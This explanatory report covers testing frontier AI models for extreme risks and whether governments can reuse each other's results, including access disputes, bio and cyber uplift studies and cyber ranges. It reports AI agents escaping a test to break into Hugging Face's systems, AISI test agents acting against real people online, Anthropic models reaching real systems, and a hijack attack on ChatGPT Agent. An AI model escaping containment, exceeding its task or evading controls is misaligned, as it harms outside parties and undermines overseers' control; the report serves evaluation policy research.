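# Testing foundation models for extreme risks, and whether countries can use each other's results

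## What an AI safety assessment is and what it takes for another country to use it

An AI safety assessment is the process of judging how much harm an AI model could cause and whether its developer has done enough to prevent it. Assessments of the most capable models focus on very large harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, or loss of human control over the model. A handful of companies in a few countries build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so several governments often want the same model assessed. Each government can test the model itself or use another's findings. How well the second option works depends on interoperability, the degree to which people working under one country's rules can understand, compare or use an assessment made under another's.

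*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. A chatbot, a programming assistant and a search engine may all use the same foundation model, and each inherits its abilities. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, that measures something about a model. An assessment includes choosing which risks to examine, running evaluations, interpreting the results and making a final judgement. Some writers do not distinguish the two terms. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) applies "safety assessment" to any method of measuring a system's safety, including a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score). *International AI Safety Report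 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by experts from more than 30 countries, defines evaluations as "systematic assessments".

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what stops it

In May 2023, twenty-one researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profit groups published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early case for testing models for catastrophic harm. They pointed out that developers already tested for bias, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text, but that very few tests looked for catastrophic risks. The paper defines an extreme risk as the possibility that a model causes or enables a catastrophe, meaning roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or severe disruption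 of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states. It excludes harm from a model that is merely bad at an important job, because ordinary accuracy tests can find that, and harm that depends mainly on how society adopts the technology, because testing the model reveals little about it.

The paper mainly distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when testers help it do its best. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (getting out of its own computer system and running copies of itself elsewhere). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up one philosophical account of capability, in which a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X by "trying". The same framework separates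 competence (having an ability) from performance (successfully displaying it). Testers see only performance, so when a model fails, it may lack the ability or they may have asked badly. They therefore put much of their work into elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or further training the model until it shows its full ability.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose. Shevlane and colleagues called this an alignment evaluation and wanted testers to look for models that pursue goals nobody gave them, seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. They expected it to be the harder kind to build. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* criticizes current practice on the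 same grounds, because most safety tests still resemble questionnaires even though developers now deploy models as agents that act on computers for long stretches.

Assessors need to measure both a model's capabilities and its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, treats capabilities as the source of the hazard and propensities as one factor in how likely harm is. But a well-behaved model can still do damage if a criminal persuades it to help. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

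Safeguards, such as a refusal the developer has trained into the model or a filter on its answers, are meant to keep criminals from using a model's dangerous abilities. Shevlane and colleagues had listed resistance to malicious users among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should check. Testers have since made it a third kind of test, which makes sense because many safeguards are not part of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes between measures that stop attackers with access from getting harmful output, measures that stop attackers from getting access, and measures that keep both working over time. AISI asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe them, gather evidence that they work (partly from people hired to break them),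 plan regular retests as new attacks appear, and then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The retests matter, since a competition cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) turned up more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

Testers usually want safeguards off for a capability evaluation and must have them on for a safeguard evaluation. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers frequently give the US government's testing centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Two laboratories can therefore both be accurate when one reports that a model writes working attack code and the other that it refuses to. Readers in another country need to know which version each laboratory tested.

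### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, since a company's staff know how they built the model and can reach parts of it that outsiders cannot. Governments have also set up testing bodies. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something similar, and ten governments' bodies cooperate in a network called NAAIMES. The two most prominent are AISI in London and the US centre at the standards agency NIST, which was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither has regulatory power over developers. The two have an agreement to share research and model testing. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White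 House*, CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Independent evaluators test models too. ARC Evals, a team at a non-profit research centre, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release in 2023. AP notes that developers can limit such groups' access or dispense with their evaluations.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

People in this field use "safety" and "security" with overlapping meanings. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for harm in general and "security" for harm that involves an adversary. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference, such as hacking or a leak of its code. A model that would help a terrorist is therefore a security problem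 by the Center's definition and a safety problem by theirs. The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the Center feared that its focus would narrow. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change, already puts chemical, biological and cyber misuse among its priorities.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears throughout China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's own English title uses "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

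The larger difference is in what the word covers, which a better translation would not change. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that developers must guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Sample test questions published with the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The article disputes the view of Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese and Western thinking on catastrophic risk is converging. The two views are partly compatible, since a Chinese company can fear losing control of a model as much as an American one does and still have to satisfy the censor. But the standard's main figure is a pass rate. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that, in CSET's translation, can draw risky outputs from the model, and at least 90 percent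 of sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 risks. This rate shows how often a model fails, but little about the worst that a skilled attacker could get from it.

### Five levels, from a test in London to a decision in Brussels

Interoperability comes in degrees. Suppose AISI, in London, tests a new frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The testers build a replica of a company's network, remove the model's safeguards, and give it ten attempts to break in and reach a protected database. It succeeds six times. They send their report to the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, which oversees the most capable models under EU law.

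The officials need shared terms to understand the report, but "systemic risk" has more than one meaning. In the EU's AI Act, it means risk from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which can include the capability to carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues classify cyberattacks as malicious use and reserve "systemic" for effects that arise from how AI changes work, institutions and society. An official in Brussels who read in the London report that nobody examined systemic risks could conclude that nobody had examined the report's actual subject.

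Checking the finding requires shared methods as well as shared terms. Brussels would have to know how the testers laid out the network, what tools and hints they gave the model, how much computing time each attempt had, and what counted as reaching the database. London may have good reason to withhold some of this. The methods that draw out more of a model's dangerous abilities often determine its score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest between countries, but warns that these methods could be sensitive to share.

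Suppose Brussels gets the full method, repeats the test and sees three successes in ten attempts, where London saw six. Even then, their results are comparable only if both offices tested the same version of the model, were equally skilled at elicitation, and made enough attempts for chance to even out. If the attempts are independent, London's result fits any true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and Brussels's fits any from about 7 to 65 percent. These ranges overlap so much that nobody could tell whether the offices disagree. With sixty successes in a hundred attempts, London's range would shrink to roughly 50 to 70 percent.

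Accepting a result means that Brussels uses London's test in place of its own. If the authorities formally agree to do this in both directions, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. Brussels has to trust the institution as well as the result. It must believe that AISI is competent, that neither the developer nor a minister pressured it, and that it had adequate access to the model. Brussels also needs legal authority to rely on a foreign finding. A finding that a model is dangerous is probably easier to accept than a finding that it is safe. If the model broke into the network, Brussels only has to believe that London recorded the event accurately. If the model failed, a more skilful team might have succeeded, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case. A country with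 no testers could skip the earlier levels and accept all of London's results, but it would have no way to notice a mistake.

Even if one government fully accepts the other's test result, the two may disagree about whether six break-ins out of ten are too many. To decide together what risk is tolerable, they must agree on how much danger they will accept for the sake of a useful product, and no measurement can settle that. Bengio and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk a person or organisation is willing to take on, and a risk threshold as the limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers action. Based on the same test, Britain might let the developer release the model with a strong filter, while Brussels might want it held back out of concern for hospitals with old software.

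*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently, into technical interoperability, which is the connection of different systems' infrastructure, and regulatory interoperability, which is intentional overlap and consistency between rules. Technical interoperability would help an evaluator in Brussels run test software from London, so it belongs with shared methods. Regulatory interoperability could cover terms, methods and thresholds where legislators write them into law, but two countries with identical rules could still refuse each other's results.

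Howell and Ifayemi come closer to that problem in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI. They distinguish "policy interoperability", which concerns how well the provisions of different frameworks fit together, from an "institutional" kind, in which public bodies align their work closely enough to cooperate or to recognise each other's functions. They mention mutual recognition of evaluations as a possibility once safety institutes have developed trusted ways of testing. Neither set of categories has an obvious place for comparable results, perhaps because comparability is a question of measurement, which law and software can only help with.

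Howell and Ifayemi want governments to agree early on thresholds for which models are powerful enough to need extra rules. Governments can agree on these and still differ over how much risk from those models is acceptable. Howell and Ifayemi also reject interoperability as an end in itself and warn against settling on a lowest common denominator. A crude test is easy to copy and compare. But in the London case, if AISI's network were so unrealistic that a dangerous model failed to break in, every government that accepted the result would make the same error, which a second team with a better network might have caught.

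## Who gets to test a model, and with what access

A second team can catch the first team's mistake only if it has access to the same model. The developer usually decides who gets access and how much. More access lets testers answer more questions about risk, though no single kind of access is enough to answer all of them.

### From the public product to the weights

Anyone can test a model through its public interface, the website or paid connection that customers use. This can show how the product responds to customers, including whether it refuses a dangerous request and whether an attacker can persuade it to comply. It doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards, because a model may be able to do what it refuses to do. The results also come too late to affect the release. The developer can change the product at any time, so a second tester may not get the same version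 as the first.

A pre-release interface gives chosen testers access to a model while a bad result can still delay the launch or lead to a repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's testing centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff learned how the system worked before release and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time.

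Early testers still depend on the developer's timetable, and the developer may keep training the model after they finish. The developer may also control what the public learns. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes and three private evaluators among its outside testers, and said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

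Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to learn the worst it can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AISI, as a trusted partner, can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking requests. But a model with its filters off may still refuse requests because its developer trained it to, and testers need a different version of the model to get past those refusals. Two laboratories that both report testing "without safeguards" may therefore have run different tests. Neither test would show how well the public product's safeguards work, or why the model behaves as it does.

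Checkpoints and training data help answer the second of those questions. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. A tester can compare checkpoints to find out when a bad tendency appeared, and the training records may show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded it. A tester can also search the training data for the questions used in an evaluation. But a tester can learn little from these materials about how the model behaves once the developer's staff put it to work, and would need the logs of that work as well.

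The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A tester with a full copy can run the model on its own computers, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal workings. Only a tester with this access can find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. This access is also best for repeating a test, since two governments can run the same file. Anyone can test an open-weight model this way, and governments have tested such models from rival countries. But the weights come without the training data or the product's filters and monitoring, so a tester who has only the weights may know less about where a behaviour came from than one who has seen the training checkpoints. Developers of closed models have a strong reason to refuse this access, because they cannot recall a leaked copy.

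### The American request to withhold models from AISI

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It relies on the goodwill of developers, the most important of which are American. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. A committee of British MPs concluded in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology (MLex, *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff*, 2026).

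On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI did not receive it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations had the model, and it was working with the US government to widen access.

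On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies", and had done so with every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

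Reports differ on what the review was meant to protect. According to Stan, it was meant to make sure that "US systems" were secure before partners got the models. Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg story, says it was meant to make sure that the models themselves were secure. If "systems" means American computer networks, the request was for time to secure those networks before partners got the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws endangers everyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional holder is another place it could leak from. That is a serious reason for a delay, but it would apply again to every stronger model. If the concern was the security of the models, it is harder to explain why one of the world's most experienced testing teams was kept out.

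The British government avoided a public quarrel. An official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while the government's statement said that AISI still worked closely with Washington and the companies, and that "no country can tackle [the risks] alone". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that he gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. AISI added that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out. British officials privately worried about a wider protectionist shift, according to a Financial Times report that IT Pro cites.

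The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request, and the next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Narayan had lobbied for the change and, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, credited it to a gathering of ministers and technology executives with King Charles.

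Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks. The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not list all the models under test. The one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which was not named in the reported request. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

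Voluntary access lasts only as long as the company and its government want it to. A British law could require companies to share models with AISI, but an American developer might then face conflicting demands from the British and American governments.

The episode also bears on whether one country can use another's results. In September 2026 no other government could repeat an American test of Mythos 5.1. The US testing centre had stopped publishing its research, and Cybersecurity Dive reported earlier that year, when the centre took on its new voluntary tests, that it was unclear what standards it would use. If American officials had told the British government that the model was safe, the government could have accepted or ignored the finding but not checked it.

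### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Private evaluators depend on developers too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days there in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.

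In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In October METR described what that would ideally mean for experiments on unreleased models. Evaluators would be able to use the company's code, including its training code, and its computing systems much as an employee studying the same questions could.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce examines how models behave and how well developers test them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI counted the agreements towards its commitments under the White House Accord. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quote the terms at length.

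| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, over four months | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
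| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents and approved staff, over six weeks | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
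| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which the companies do not define | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors will see far more than a customer does, and some of the terms protect their independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

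OpenAI nevertheless controls much of what they can learn. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

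Mother Jones argues that the investigation isn't independent because OpenAI has the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms of the investigation support much of the criticism. thezvi thinks the four organisations are well chosen and the work is worth doing, but raises a perhaps more important objection, that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

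Limits on access matter most when an assessor finds nothing wrong. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. A single log could disprove this claim, but Apollo can search only the logs it receives. A foreign regulator reading a report that found no problems could not see the evidence behind a redaction either.

### Why dangerous tests need secure premises

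When testers switch off a model's filters and give it tools and freedom to act, the laboratory's security has to protect the public instead. It must contain the model's actions and keep out anyone who wants to use the unfiltered model or steal the test materials, which in biology may themselves be hazardous.

AISI had an incident of this kind in late July 2026 and reported it in August. In ten of 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no real harm, partly because a person outside the institute had spotted and rejected the most serious attempt.

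AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their enclosure. It did this because a human attacker would have such access, and it had also switched off the developers' filters. It acknowledged that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited the judgement quickly enough. The agents' activity had begun three days before AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task appeared to the agent to be impossible to solve by permitted means. Such errors make a test less informative and less safe.

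AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of each test, and reviewed the design of its evaluations and test environments. It could then resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes may make the results less accurate. An agent that cannot reach the open internet lacks a resource that a real attacker has, so it may score lower, and new results may not be comparable with old ones. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic.

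A fault at one testing company can also lead a developer to suspend other testers' access. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. It then suspended all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The testing company, Irregular, later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same underlying problem in one test scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on these cases, argues that testers should record the exact configuration of every run so that they can tell customers months later whether a newly discovered fault affected their results. A government that relies on another government's test would need the same record.

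### Secret test questions

Testers also have to decide who may see the test. If the questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may repeat memorised answers. In a capability evaluation, this makes the model look more able, and so more dangerous, than it is. In a test of safeguards or propensities, it can make the model look safer than it is, since the developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to do well on those questions. Keeping the questions secret is the simplest protection.

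Some of the questions governments use to test models have to stay secret. AISI has argued since its early days that state testers are particularly able to build national-security information into their evaluations. A private laboratory may not know which step in making a weapon is hardest, and a government that does know won't publish it.

Whether testers can keep their questions secret also depends on their level of access. Questions sent through a developer's interface go to the developer's computers, so the tester has to trust the company not to keep them or train on them. A government with classified questions would do better to run the model on its own machines, but that requires the weights, which developers are least willing to hand over.

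Outsiders can't tell whether a secret test's questions were too easy, whether its answer key had mistakes, or whether it measured the ability that matters to an attacker. Publishing a few sample questions helps a little, though readers have to trust that the samples are typical. A second government with security-cleared staff could inspect the whole set if the first were willing to show it. Without that inspection, a foreign authority has almost no way to evaluate a low score on a classified test. Testers who have used a model to discover a software flaw can at least show the flaw to the software's maker without revealing anything else about the test.

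## How dangerous capabilities are tested

To work out which abilities matter to an attacker, testers write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how someone, or the AI model itself, could cause a particular harm. For a biological attack by an amateur, the steps might be planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and release. Testers look for the steps where people now fail, because a model adds little danger by helping with steps that are already easy. They then build tasks that stand in for those steps, measure how well people do without the model, and decide what score, or what improvement on that result, would be alarming.

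If testers misjudge what stops amateurs from causing harm, their later results can mislead. For example, if amateurs fail because of clumsy laboratory technique, a model could get full marks on a written virology exam without making them any more dangerous. Results also depend on the human comparison testers choose. Some have compared a model's answers with those of practising virologists, while others have compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet or a different model. Two governments could therefore both report a 50 percent "uplift" (the improvement in people's performance when they use a model) but have measured quite different things.

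### Biology and chemistry

The cheapest tests are question sets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) draws on eight of them, ranging from multiple-choice questions to "agentic" problems, which a model works through over many steps with software tools. Models have done very well on such sets. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

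A high score means the model can supply expert knowledge when an expert has written the question. An amateur may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out the instructions. A low score is more reassuring, because a model that can't tell why an experiment failed is unlikely to help a beginner fix one. But this holds only if the testers brought out the model's full ability and the questions cover the difficult steps.

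CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, has developed a chemistry question set called DualChem with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. CAISSI chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the 600 questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are "dual-use", meaning a chemist could have a good reason to ask them but a poisoner could misuse the answers. Scale has kept the questions private.

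Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically got about 50 percent of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

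A score of 67 percent on DualChem doesn't show how much a model would help a novice. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study this uplift, but the scores come from models answering alone. Measuring uplift would require testing novices with and without a model, then checking that they could use the answers. A high score is a reason to examine a model more closely, but a low one could reflect either a lack of knowledge or, if refusals lose marks, caution. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards to find out which.

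In expert-graded tasks, specialists mark longer work, such as a complete laboratory plan, against a list of what a workable plan must contain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early studies of this general kind. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that those with GPT-4 and the internet did at most mildly better than those with the internet alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model.

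The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which the AI developer Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection compared the help they got from its new model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, using a grading list of 14 elements. Such comparisons are meant to measure marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to that from models people can already use. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier, and that the difference between the models was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because, like many small studies, it could easily have missed a real effect, and because a comparison of two models can find them equal when both are very helpful.

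#### Trials in a real laboratory

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign some people to use a model and others to work without one, so any consistent difference between the groups comes from the model. On computer-based biology tasks, the difference can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* recruited ten people with no science background for the multiple-choice and written tasks, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience for the coding and agentic tasks. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

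*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of novices in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

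Between June and August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

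| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

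Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the first row is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which produced the last row. This analysis suggests a modest benefit, with an 85.5 percent probability that the benefit is above zero. They chose it after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

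Other results are also consistent with a modest benefit. The model users had a higher completion rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But on the DNA task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices probably gained so much on the computer and so little at the bench partly because a model can't do physical work such as pipetting, and written answers are what models produce best. The two studies also measured different things, accuracy in one and completed laboratory work in the other, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is not an exact measure of how much the gain shrinks in a laboratory.

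How large an uplift should cause alarm is a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper limits in the table are well below five, so the trial makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for these models and these novices, but a twofold uplift remains possible.

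A large effect in such a trial would be the strongest evidence of danger that any biology test can produce, because real people would have done laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. A small effect is reassuring only about the people and models in the trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist who gets stuck on one step might gain far more. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new study designs to measure uplift for experts, and for trials about every six months to check whether question sets still predict anything. It describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable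 models.

### Cyberattack

Tests of hacking ability can be much more realistic, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. Testers can also check automatically whether an attack succeeded.

The simplest cyber tests isolate one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or evading a detection tool. A model can be good at each skill and still fail to combine them, so testers also set scenarios in which it must plan an attack, carry it out and recover when something goes wrong. The testing company Irregular uses both kinds of test, as well as FrontierCyber, a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once. It averaged 59 percent on the scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6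 Sol. On FrontierCyber, it solved 63 percent of the "easy" challenges, 30 percent of the "medium" and 39 percent of the "hard", compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "elite" challenge.

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This may be chance, or the difficulty labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who sets a warning threshold based on those labels, such as solving half the hard challenges.

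A model that scores high on isolated tasks is useful to a skilled hacker who can do the rest, but it may not be able to run an attack by itself. Low scores are fairly good evidence that it couldn't, since an attack requires many of the same skills.

#### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practice attacks. Experts design AISI's ranges, and until recently they arranged the computers, services and vulnerabilities in a chain from a first foothold to the target. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version completed the same range in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial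 control system, in three of ten.

Each attempt at The Last Ones was limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It also acknowledged that its ranges lacked defences that real networks often have, including people actively defending the network, and had no penalties for setting off alerts.

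The range was also limited because its designers had planted a route to the target. Solving it therefore didn't show whether a model could find a route that nobody knew about, which is what a company with good security wants to know.

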